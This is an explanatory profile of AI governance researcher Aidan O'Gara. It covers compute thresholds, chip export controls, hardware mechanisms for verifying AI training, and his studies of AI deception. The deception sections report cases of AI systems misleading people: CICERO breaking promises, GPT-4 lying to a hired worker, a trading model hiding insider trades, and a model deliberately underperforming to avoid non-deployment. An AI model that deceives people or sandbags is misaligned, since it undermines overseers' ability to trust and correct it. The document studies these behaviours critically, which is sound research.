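# Aidan O'Gara's work on AI deception and on hardware verification of AI development

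## O'Gara's career and the ideas his work relies on

Aidan O'Gara is a researcher and grantmaker in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, institutions and technical tools can steer the development of artificial intelligence. He works for Longview Philanthropy, an organization that advises wealthy donors, and is studying for a doctorate at the University of Oxford. His research has mainly been on AI deception and on hardware verification of AI development. In 2023 he published an experiment on lying by language models and co-wrote a survey of deception by AI systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for computer chips that could let outsiders verify how the chips' owners use them.

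### Career

Before moving into AI research, O'Gara spent three years leading the data science team at a fintech startup, according to Longview Philanthropy's staff page, *Aidan O'Gara*. The company was Stride Funding, according to The Org's profile, *Aidan O'Gara*. The Org is a directory of company staff and so a second-hand source, but its account is consistent with the biographies his employers publish and adds detail.

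O'Gara then held several short research positions. The Org lists policy research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, and an internship at Cornell University on how well large language models can deceive. At the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, he worked as a technical writer and produced a weekly newsletter with 10,000 readers. Issues from October 2023, which he posted with co-authors under the name aogara, covered US export controls and the White House's new executive order on AI. He also did contract research for Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, and held a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's fellows spend three months on a research project, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*.

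O'Gara is a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Professors Michael Osborne and Robert Trager supervise him, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Aidan O'Gara*.

O'Gara joined Longview Philanthropy in May 2024, according to The Org. Longview has advised major donors since 2018, mainly people who give more than $1 million a year. At one point its AI grantmaking team consisted of O'Gara and one colleague. Longview described his focus as technical research on AI safety in the spring of 2025, but by June 2026 he led its grantmaking on US AI policy. He is also the contact for donors to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, which supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. O'Gara has explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as aog, that Longview estimates the cost-effectiveness of possible grants and issues its own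 calls for proposals, including one on hardware.

He may not stay in this post. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. On his mentor page for its Winter 2027 intake, O'Gara describes himself as a Longview grantmaker and part-time doctoral student, but adds that he is "sorting out some career plans" that will affect which projects he supports. His forum profile still listed Longview as his employer in October 2026.

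In a forum discussion of how ruthlessly AI systems might behave, O'Gara argued that institutions might help humans live alongside systems whose goals differ from theirs. He pointed out that institutions already get useful behavior out of companies and warring states, which also pursue their own interests with little restraint. Guarantees of religious liberty allowed people with opposed beliefs to live together after Europe's wars of religion. Elections give a losing faction a peaceful way back to power, which weakens its reason to start a civil war. Property rights make trade a better option than theft. O'Gara grants that two parties with exactly opposite preferences cannot cooperate, but most rivals agree that some outcomes are better than others.

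The argument depends on courts being able to enforce property law. That law restrains a company because a court can find out what the company did and punish it. It would not restrain an AI system in the same way if the system hid its actions well or if no court could switch it off.

### Chips, clusters and training compute

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for this arithmetic. Advanced models typically need thousands of them, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* Developers join the chips into a cluster, with connections fast enough for all of them to train one model together. Each chip does only part of the work and must constantly exchange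 results with the others, so the same chips scattered across separate offices would be far less useful.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a single training run it is the product of three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

If a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster does 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

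The figure of 4 × 10^14 operations a second is an assumption. An H100's peak rate is close to 10^15 in the number format commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip ran at only 3 × 10^14, the same run would take about 39 days. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, at the original rate, it would take 289 days. The total would still be 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot lower a model's training compute by using fewer chips for longer.

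A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or order imposes duties. Lawmakers like using training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

The hardware has further advantages for a regulator, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including O'Gara's supervisor Trager, set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers, inspectors can count chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. They also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power in the hands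 of whoever runs them.

### The 2023 executive order

The United States adopted compute thresholds in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their development plans, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a fuller definition, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The cluster in the example above would pass the lower threshold in 42 minutes.

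The order relied on companies to calculate and report their own totals. O'Gara has examined a looser arrangement from the same period. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Nobody published the text, so outsiders could not establish what the companies had promised. Writing as aog, O'Gara reviewed the speech and the government's press release. He concluded that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments.

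### The Epoch study of biology models

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined which models the lower threshold would cover. The evidence for O'Gara's part in the study is indirect. The Org credits him with co-authoring an Epoch report on biology and machine learning, and his Oxford biography lists trends in AI tools for biology among his earlier research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, cites the study under Nicole Maug's name alone. It is safest to treat the study as joint work in which his share is unknown.

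A biological sequence model learns from strings of letters, much as a language model learns from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists can write it as a string, using one letter for each of the roughly twenty common kinds. A model that has learned the patterns in billions of such strings can help predict a protein's shape or design a new one. The lower threshold reflects the concern that the same abilities could help someone design a toxin or alter a virus.

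Epoch's researchers collected details of nearly a hundred of these models. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, was clearly over the threshold. Its developers ran 768 Nvidia A100 chips, an older design than the H100, from January 18 to June 30, 2023, and used about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster would do the same work in a little over four hours. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

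The researchers also estimated that training compute for biology models had grown by a factor of 8.7 to 10.4 a year over six years. At that rate, the models just below the line would have had successors above it within about a year. The estimate was rough because the models varied so much in size that a single growth curve fitted them poorly. The researchers therefore left out the smallest training runs. The range reflects the three cut-offs they tried, and they acknowledged that there was no principled way to choose one.

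Later data suggest that the fast growth was already ending. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov, writing for Epoch, examined a larger set of more than 360 models and found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterward. If training compute had kept growing eightfold a year for two years after xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest runs would have reached nearly 4 × 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Epoch AI has since counted 1,196 biology models released from about September 2024 onward, and the largest recorded training runs among the biology-specific ones used around 10^24 operations.

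The study's most useful finding for policy was a gap in the order's wording. The lower threshold applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data." Epoch estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average length of 200 amino acids, and counting each amino acid as one token (the unit of text that a model processes), they contain 1.4 trillion tokens. A general-purpose model with 10^25 operations of training compute is typically trained on around 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include all of these sequences, and they would make up only about a seventh of the training data. The biology threshold would not apply to the model, even though its training compute would be a hundred times higher than that threshold, and the model would fall below the general threshold.

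The language model Galactica-120B was already a small-scale example of this gap. Its training used more than 10^23 operations and included protein and gene databases, but most of the data was text, so the model probably fell outside the biology rule. Epoch's researchers suggested, without testing it, that such mixed models might match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones. A rule based on the absolute amount of biological data, instead of its share, would close the gap, but it would also cover general models whose developers had no particular interest in biology.

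President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both reporting thresholds. Peppin and colleagues note the revocation in the 2025 version of their paper. The gap in the wording therefore no longer has any legal effect, but anyone drafting a new threshold for a particular kind of model will still have to decide which models belong to that kind.

Compute thresholds in biology also face a more basic objection. Epoch now considers the quantity and quality of data, more than compute, the main limit on what biology models can do, and suspects that compute matters even less for misuse. If so, a small model trained on carefully chosen data could be more dangerous than a large one above the threshold. Testing each model directly would avoid this problem, but O'Gara wrote on the forum that most of the answers he had seen on how to evaluate the risks of biological design tools were very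 uncertain and offered no great solutions. He asked what it would take to build reliable tests.

### Export controls and their loopholes

Compute thresholds apply to developers within a government's jurisdiction. For developers abroad, the United States has relied mainly on export controls, laws that restrict the sale of certain goods to certain countries, often by requiring a license. These controls cover the most advanced AI chips, and China is the main target. The policy loosened somewhat in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider exports to China case by case for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, while most other sales remained largely off limits.

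O'Gara studied loopholes in these controls, according to his Oxford biography. The Org links this work to a report on graphics chips during his GovAI fellowship. Neither source gives the report's title or describes its findings.

A separate study by IAPS describes a loophole for consumer graphics chips, which US companies sell for video games. Some of these chips can also handle demanding AI work, but the export controls largely exempt them, so a buyer who cannot legally get data-center chips might use gaming chips instead. This is legal, and the government can close the loophole by rewriting the rule. Smuggling is harder to stop because it is already illegal and officials have to find the chips. Congress has taken up smuggling in the Chip Security Act, which was still in the legislative process in April 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues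 that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

Even perfectly enforced export controls only determine who receives chips. They give the government no information about what a lawful buyer trains on those chips, or whether the training uses more than 10^26 operations in total.

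## The 2023 studies of deception by AI systems

O'Gara's 2023 research was about how AI models behave, and in particular whether language models can mislead others. Knowing how much compute was used to train a model reveals little about its behavior.

### The murder game

In *Hoodwinked* (2023), a single-author paper, O'Gara tested language models in a text-based murder mystery that resembles the party game Mafia. Players start in a locked house with four rooms and must find a hidden key to escape. One of them is secretly the killer and must murder the others before they get out. Anyone in the same room sees the murder. After each murder, every survivor makes a short statement about who did it. They then vote simultaneously, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. If that player is the killer, the innocent players win.

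A computer program ran the game and sent each player a written description of the situation, with a numbered list of possible actions. The language model replied with a number or, during discussions, with a statement of up to 50 tokens. The killer's instructions were to kill everyone and avoid suspicion, and they ended with "Tonight, deception is your friend."

The players were the OpenAI models GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete. O'Gara tested each model as the killer against innocent players controlled by each of the four, for a total of 16 matchups of 50 or 100 games each. No people took part in these experiments, but he put a version online for the public to play and planned to publish the results separately.

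To measure the effect of discussion, O'Gara also ran games in which the survivors voted without talking first. When GPT-3 Curie played every part, the group banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 32% to 43%. Players who had not seen the murder benefited most, because they had no other way to learn who did it.

However, discussion made some eyewitnesses less accurate. Curie eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time with it. O'Gara attributes the drop to the killer's lies, since a witness already knows the answer and has nothing to gain from listening. That is plausible, but the longer prompts that discussion produced may also have confused Curie, which was a weak model. When a prompt became too long for the GPT-3 models, the program cut the earliest turns. Games in which the survivors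 discussed something harmless would have helped to separate the two explanations. GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses always voted for the killer, with or without discussion, so the killer's denials had no measurable effect on them.

O'Gara also doesn't report how often innocent players made false statements, so it is hard to tell how much of what the killers said was deception and how much was the ordinary unreliability of early language models. In one game that O'Gara reprints, Bob killed Tim in the kitchen, and Sally told the group she had seen it. Bob answered that he had been in the hallway the whole time and that Sally was shifting the blame. Lena, who had seen nothing, sided with Bob, and the two of them voted Sally out. But Bob's prompt before the murder listed only Tim in the kitchen with him, so Sally either walked in during that turn or invented an eyewitness account that happened to be right.

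### Whether more advanced models deceived better

O'Gara's main result is that more advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison is between two killers who played against the same model as the innocent players, and the more effective killer is the one the group banished less often. The table shows the percentage of games in which the group banished the killer, with a simple average added for each killer.

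| Killer | Against Ada | Against Curie | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 40% | 72% | 66% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 48% | 56% | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 12% | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 30.5% |

Sixteen of the comparisons are between a GPT-3 model and a later one, and the later model did better in all of them. The other eight compare Ada with Curie or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. In these, the more advanced model did better twice, tied once and did worse five times. O'Gara notes that GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most metrics.

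The data therefore show one large improvement, between GPT-3 and its successors, and no steady trend within either group. O'Gara describes the results as evidence of an inverse scaling law, meaning that a harmful behavior gets worse as models become more capable. One jump is weak evidence for a law, especially since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were built for conversation, which may have helped them in a game played by talking. The samples were also small. In 50 games, chance alone can easily move a 30% rate by 13 points in either direction, so most of the differences within a generation mean little.

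"More effective" here means harder to banish. The killer's assigned goal was to murder everyone, but the more advanced models committed barely more murders per game than the weaker ones, 1.40 against 1.38. They also let more innocent players escape in 79% of comparisons. O'Gara argues that they avoided banishment more often because of what they said during discussions. They were about as likely as weaker models to kill in front of a witness, and eyewitnesses voted against them nearly as often. But players who had not seen a murder were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons.

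Later models were also better at catching killers. Innocent players using the two GPT-3 models banished the killer in 32% of games on average, compared with nearly 55% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the killer and the innocent players used models from the same generation, the killer did only slightly better with the later models, being banished in about 40% of games on average, compared with 44% for the GPT-3 models.

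### What the survey counts as deception

Later in 2023, O'Gara co-wrote the survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023). *AI Deception* argues that a range of AI systems have already learned to deceive people, and cites *Hoodwinked* among more than a dozen examples. It also states that the larger models in *Hoodwinked* "committed more murders," which is hard to justify from a difference of 0.02 murders per game.

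O'Gara is the third of five authors. Peter Park and Simon Goldstein jointly led the project and did most of the planning and writing. The other two authors are Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks. The project began as a critique of a single Meta system. According to the contribution statement, O'Gara joined after the project had grown into a general survey, was central to planning the survey and contributed substantially to the writing. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) published the final version in the journal *Patterns* on May 10, 2024, with the authors in the same order.

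The survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. An occasional error does not qualify, because the false beliefs must form a regular pattern that results from the system pursuing that outcome.

Philosophers traditionally define lying as saying something you believe to be false so that the listener will believe it. Applying that definition to an AI system would require settling whether the system believes anything, and Park and colleagues do not want regulation to wait for an answer. In an appendix, they argue that some systems may well have beliefs and goals, drawing on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by the material that produces it. On some versions of this view, if the best explanation of a system's behavior is that it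 has a certain goal, that is evidence that it has that goal.

Park and colleagues also consider the suggestion, from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, that language models play roles and do not really believe what they write. They reply that a model can learn to play a deceptive role, and that the listener ends up with a false belief either way. This is a good answer if the concern is fraud, but it is less helpful for predicting whether a model will deceive its developers unprompted, because that depends on which roles the model adopts by itself.

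The definition is also broad. It includes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, and models that repeat popular misconceptions because their training text contained them. The authors acknowledge that these cases are more complicated than strategic deception but argue that all of them create related risks.

### CICERO's promises

The survey's main case is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers on the eve of World War I. They negotiate and form alliances before submitting their moves, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta said it had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful." It used a "truthful" subset of its training data and taught CICERO to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. When Meta released CICERO, Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that it would never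 intentionally backstab, because its messages reflected its current plans.

Park and colleagues searched Meta's game records for counterexamples. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, at England's expense. CICERO then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Lewis's account allows for an honest promise followed by a change of plan, but here CICERO made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England. In another game, CICERO explained its absence during a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

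These examples disprove the claim that CICERO never set out to mislead another player, but the survey does not say how often it did so. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured one form of deception in 24 new games between CICERO and people. They used software to translate messages into proposed moves, then compared what each player had agreed to do with what the player did. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other.

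Only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and it missed almost a third of the real ones. It could not detect a false promise of a general alliance, and it counted honest changes of mind as broken promises. If the software made these errors equally often for CICERO and the human players, CICERO still broke its word less often than they did. But the human players, who knew that some of their opponents were bots, suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people.

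It is also unclear whether lying helped CICERO win. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception contributed to its overwhelming victory in the North Sea game. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play one another in 180 games with different levels of communication. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers (the territories that decide the game), within the margin of error, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games against people, but its attempts to persuade them succeeded only 10.9% of the time, about half the rate people achieved with each other. Meta overstated CICERO's honesty, but the survey also exaggerated when it called CICERO "an expert liar."

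### Other evidence, risks and remedies

The survey's other examples come from games, simulations and early language models. In each case below, the deceptive behavior helped with what the system was optimizing for.

| System | What it did | What it was optimizing for |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft II* | Sent troops to one area to distract from an attack elsewhere | Winning |
| Pluribus, which plays poker | Bet heavily without the best cards, so that opponents folded | Winning |
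| A Meta negotiation system | Feigned interest in items so that it could later give them up as a concession | A better deal |
| Simulated organisms | Replicated slowly only while a test was checking for fast replication | Replication |
| A simulated robot hand | Hovered between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to grasp the ball | Approval from human reviewers |
| GPT-4 | Told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve an "I'm not a robot" test | Completing its assigned task |

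The robot hand is the most instructive of these cases. The system had no representation of the person watching. Reviewers approved footage that looked like a successful grasp, and training reinforced whatever behavior produced it. The GPT-4 case is closer to ordinary lying, since the model reasoned in writing that it needed an excuse. A human evaluator gave it several hints, though none suggested lying.

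Park and colleagues group the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers people who use deceptive systems to commit fraud, tamper with elections or recruit terrorists. Structural effects are slower changes in society, such as political polarization from chatbots that agree with everyone. Loss of control covers systems that deceive their developers, for example by behaving well only during safety tests.

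They propose four remedies. Regulators should treat AI systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" by default, the two strictest categories in the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems would need risk assessments, activity logs and human oversight, and developers would have to delay release until reliable tests showed that a system was trustworthy. "Bot-or-not" laws would require companies to disclose when a customer is talking to an AI system and to label AI-generated images and video. The authors also want governments to fund better methods of detecting deception and want researchers to develop ways to make models less deceptive.

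The proposal on risk categories does not work well with the definition of deception. If sycophancy and repeated misconceptions count as deception, nearly every chatbot of the period was capable of it, so the category does not help a regulator decide which ones to examine first. Bot-or-not laws avoid this problem because they apply whether or not the system deceives anyone.

The authors point out that the technical remedies can also backfire. Some tests check a model's answers for inconsistencies, but training a model to pass them could teach it to lie more consistently. The survey distinguishes truthfulness, meaning that a model's statements are true, from honesty, meaning that they match the model's internal representation of the world. Making a model more truthful may involve giving it a more accurate picture of the world, including what people believe, which would also help it deceive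 them. The authors therefore recommend working on honesty separately, including with "AI lie detectors" that compare a model's output with its internal state.

### Ability and disposition

When the journal version appeared, several academics objected to its use of games. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that poker players expect bluffing and Diplomacy players expect betrayal. He added that AI systems have no concept of deceiving and use whatever options their designers leave open. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London argued that the people who set a system's goals are part of the system, and asked whether CICERO was more deceptive than the company that said it would not lie. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds defended the survey, saying its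 definition avoids unwarranted claims about what AI systems know or intend.

The survey anticipates part of this objection, arguing that methods developed for game-playing systems can spread to other products and that an ethics board might have steered Meta toward a cooperative game. *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a popular article in The Conversation that makes the same case, calls the view that such systems are harmless "short-sighted." But the survey gives no example of deceptive abilities spreading from a game-playing system to a commercial product. Its stronger evidence on this point is the robot hand and the GPT-4 case, neither of which involved a game that rewarded bluffing.

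Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a more damaging criticism, about method, in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming," the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without checking how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

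Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, ask researchers to use proper control conditions and to distinguish capability (whether a system can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to try). *Hoodwinked* had a control for discussion, but it tested only capability, because the killer's prompt recommended deception. The CICERO examples bear on propensity, since Meta had tried to train deception out. But the survey reported them as anecdotes, and a later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how common CICERO's deception was.

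Newer experiments have come closer to measuring propensity. In one described by Summerfield and colleagues, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then sometimes hid this from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. In another, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. Its score fell, and its written reasoning included a statement that it needed to underperform. Researchers have also given models hints to the right answer and found that the models' written reasoning mentioned using the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. Critics reply that many such scenarios push the model hard toward the result. One well-known set of instructions told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and added that nothing else mattered.

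By November 2025, a much larger survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), described AI deception as an empirically demonstrated risk. Its senior advisers include O'Gara's supervisor, Robert Trager. The survey attributes deception to three conditions: training that rewards it, a model capable of it, and a situation that triggers it, such as weak supervision. It adds to the 2023 definition that the system must stand to benefit from what the deceived person does, which excludes ordinary factual errors. But it also compares the listener's belief with the system's own, which brings back the question of whether AI systems have beliefs, a question Park and colleagues had tried to avoid.

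Chen and colleagues list social-deduction games, the genre of *Hoodwinked*, among the ways to expose deceptive strategies. They report that deception is hard to remove with standard safety training, because a model can learn to look well behaved without being so. They also expect models to become able to mislead the tools researchers use to inspect them. Their recommendations therefore include safeguards outside the model, such as independent audits and controls built into hardware.

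## The 2025 paper on chips that can prove how they are used

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is about controls built into hardware. Three of its ten authors, O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins, are listed as equal contributors. Kulp is affiliated with Oregon State University and RAND, a US policy research organization, and Hodgkins with the Center for AI Safety. The fourth author, James Petrie, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The other six are university researchers in hardware security, the study of how to protect electronic devices from attack: Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Ankur Srivastava.

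The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight talk on it in July 2025 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper is a research agenda. Its authors describe four mechanisms and list two dozen open questions about them, but they built no prototype and ran no experiments.

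A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function that verifies or enforces rules about how AI hardware is used, and it is built securely into that hardware or the software that runs on it. The hardware can be an AI chip, a network card or a switch that connects chips. Some HEMs would need new circuits, while others might need only an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a device.

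The general idea predates the 2025 paper. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) listed hardware security features and precise measurement of computing power among the ways to back up developers' claims. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "on-chip governance mechanisms" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. Kulp and six co-authors published a RAND paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the same month.

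### The case for building the tools early

Like Sastry and colleagues, O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms. They add that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule for these chips would leave almost all other computing unaffected. The supply chain also depends heavily on Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing and ASML for some of the machines that TSMC needs. If these companies adopted a mechanism, it would reach most of the world's new AI chips.

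The paper next argues that reliable evidence of compliance would give rivals less reason to race each other. A company or country that suspects a competitor of secretly breaking a rule will worry about falling behind if it obeys the rule itself. Each side then has a reason to race ahead, even if both would prefer to keep the rule.

These two arguments partly conflict. The short supply chain is convenient for the United States because its companies are in the US or allied countries. For the same reason, a rival government might not trust evidence from a chip that an American company designed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest partial answers, such as publishing the mechanism's design and requiring several countries to approve any change to it. The supply chain may also become less concentrated, and the paper mentions chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

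O'Gara and colleagues also argue that researchers have to start before governments know which rules they want. Significant changes to a chip's design can take several years to reach production, and meanwhile data centers fill up with chips that lack verification mechanisms. They therefore want researchers to prepare tools that governments and developers "can choose to use (or not use)" later. They particularly value approaches that would work on chips already in service.

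They offer chip companies a commercial reason to cooperate. If the US government could check where chips were, it might not need to extend export controls to countries that smugglers pass through, and Nvidia could keep selling there. The authors concede that officials might need to be extremely confident before they relaxed existing controls.

### Signed records of training

The most direct use of a HEM is to count the work each chip does and report a total that the owner cannot alter. AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to find faults and improve speed, but the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that the user could not reset. Related components called monotonic counters can only go up, and they keep their value when the power is off.

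The chip would report its count through attestation, which relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip generates both keys, shares the public one before any measurement begins, and keeps the private one in a protected component. During training, a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents, collects the readings from the meters. The protected component then combines the readings with the private key to produce a signature. A regulator who has the public key can check that the signature matches the readings. The check fails if anyone has changed a digit or the readings came from a different chip. The authors adapt this scheme from CNAS.

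For a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each chip would report about 10^21 operations, and the regulator would add up the reports. A valid signature proves which chip sent a number and that nobody changed it afterward, but not that the meter counted correctly, so the meter and its connection to the signing component need protection too. The regulator also has to know how many reports to expect. If only 80,000 of the chips reported, the total would be 8 × 10^25, and the run would appear to be under the threshold.

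O'Gara and colleagues discuss workload classification because a count of operations doesn't show what they were for. Classification would distinguish AI training from, for example, weather forecasting or answering users' questions with a finished model. Large training runs occupy many chips at a steady high rate, and the chips exchange data in characteristic patterns. Someone could write rules based on these features or train a classifier to recognize them, but training methods change, so a classifier that worked on one generation of models could fail on the next.

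Checking the content of a training run is harder still. A regulator might want to know whether the data included material on building weapons, or whether the developer had carried out a safety test. In principle, a TEE could run the regulator's test on the model without showing the regulator the model's weights or the developer the test. Checking the data is difficult in a large cluster because only some of the chips handle it, and each of those may handle only a fraction, so no single chip has a record of the whole dataset. The paper also cites Yonadav Shavit's proposal for "training transcripts," in which the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training.

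All these methods must withstand falsified measurements, disguised workloads and training divided among several providers. The main open question is how to combine protected readings from thousands of chips into one reliable statement about a training run without slowing the run down. O'Gara and colleagues are not sure TEEs are the right tool for every part of this, and suggest that simpler signing components and secure meters might be enough for counting operations.

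### Limits on the size of a cluster

The second mechanism, verifiable cluster configuration, would show a regulator which chips belong to a cluster, so the regulator could tell whether any reports are missing. It could also enforce a limit on how many chips work together, but O'Gara and colleagues would reserve this for cases where the risk is high enough and the law allows it.

The paper compares two designs. The fixed set, which comes from Kulp's RAND paper, joins a certain number of chips into a pod at the outset. These chips communicate quickly with each other but have only a slow connection to anything outside the pod. In the more flexible design, the adjustable cap, each chip has a secure identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect to it and accepts connections only up to a certain number. A regulator or another trusted body can raise or lower that number remotely.

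The fixed set is easier to understand but awkward to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a pod that accepts no new members cannot accept replacements. An adjustable cap avoids that problem, but the authors ask whether anyone can make a limit remotely adjustable without making it easier to attack.

A cap on the number of chips in a cluster could help control the very largest models, but it would do little about small specialized ones. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years, so a cap of 1,000 would make such a run impractical. The same chips would reach 10^23 operations, the old threshold for biology models, in less than three days.

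It is not obvious where in the cluster the limit should operate. Management software can monitor the whole cluster well, but the operator controls that software and might be able to alter it. Individual chips and switches are easier to secure, but they usually have information only about the devices directly connected to them. Equipment also differs between data centers.

Encryption may offer a way around this. If every chip encrypted the data it sent to other chips, only chips with the right keys could take part in a training run, and whoever issued the keys could limit the number of chips. Encrypted connections also protect model weights from theft, so developers have their own reasons to want them. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt data passing between the chip and the rest of its server. The faster links between chips would probably need additional encryption hardware, which O'Gara and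 colleagues think future chips may have anyway.

Both designs assume that a large training run needs fast connections among all its chips, but researchers are finding ways to train a single model at several distant sites with much less communication between them. In 2024 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, which it described as the first globally trained model with 10 billion parameters. Large developers also want to combine several data centers because finding enough electricity and space for one enormous site is hard. If ten pods of 1,000 chips could be combined without losing efficiency, the eight-year run would take about nine and a half months.

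Distributed training would also make records of training less informative, since a regulator could check every chip at one site and still not know how large the whole run was. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to have less effect on location checks and licenses, which apply to each chip separately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper from Oxford, proposes checking the link between a data center and the outside world instead of individual chips. Data from a run spread over several sites would normally have to pass through that link.

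Cluster limits must withstand tampering with the chips or with the instructions that set the cap. They must also withstand hidden connections between supposedly separate clusters. The most important open question is how large a pod can be, and how slow its outside connection has to be, as distributed training improves.

### Timed replies from known places

Export controls depend on where chips are, but officials have no reliable way to locate a chip after it leaves the seller. GPS is a poor solution because its signals are easy to fake and, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, often cannot penetrate the walls of a data center.

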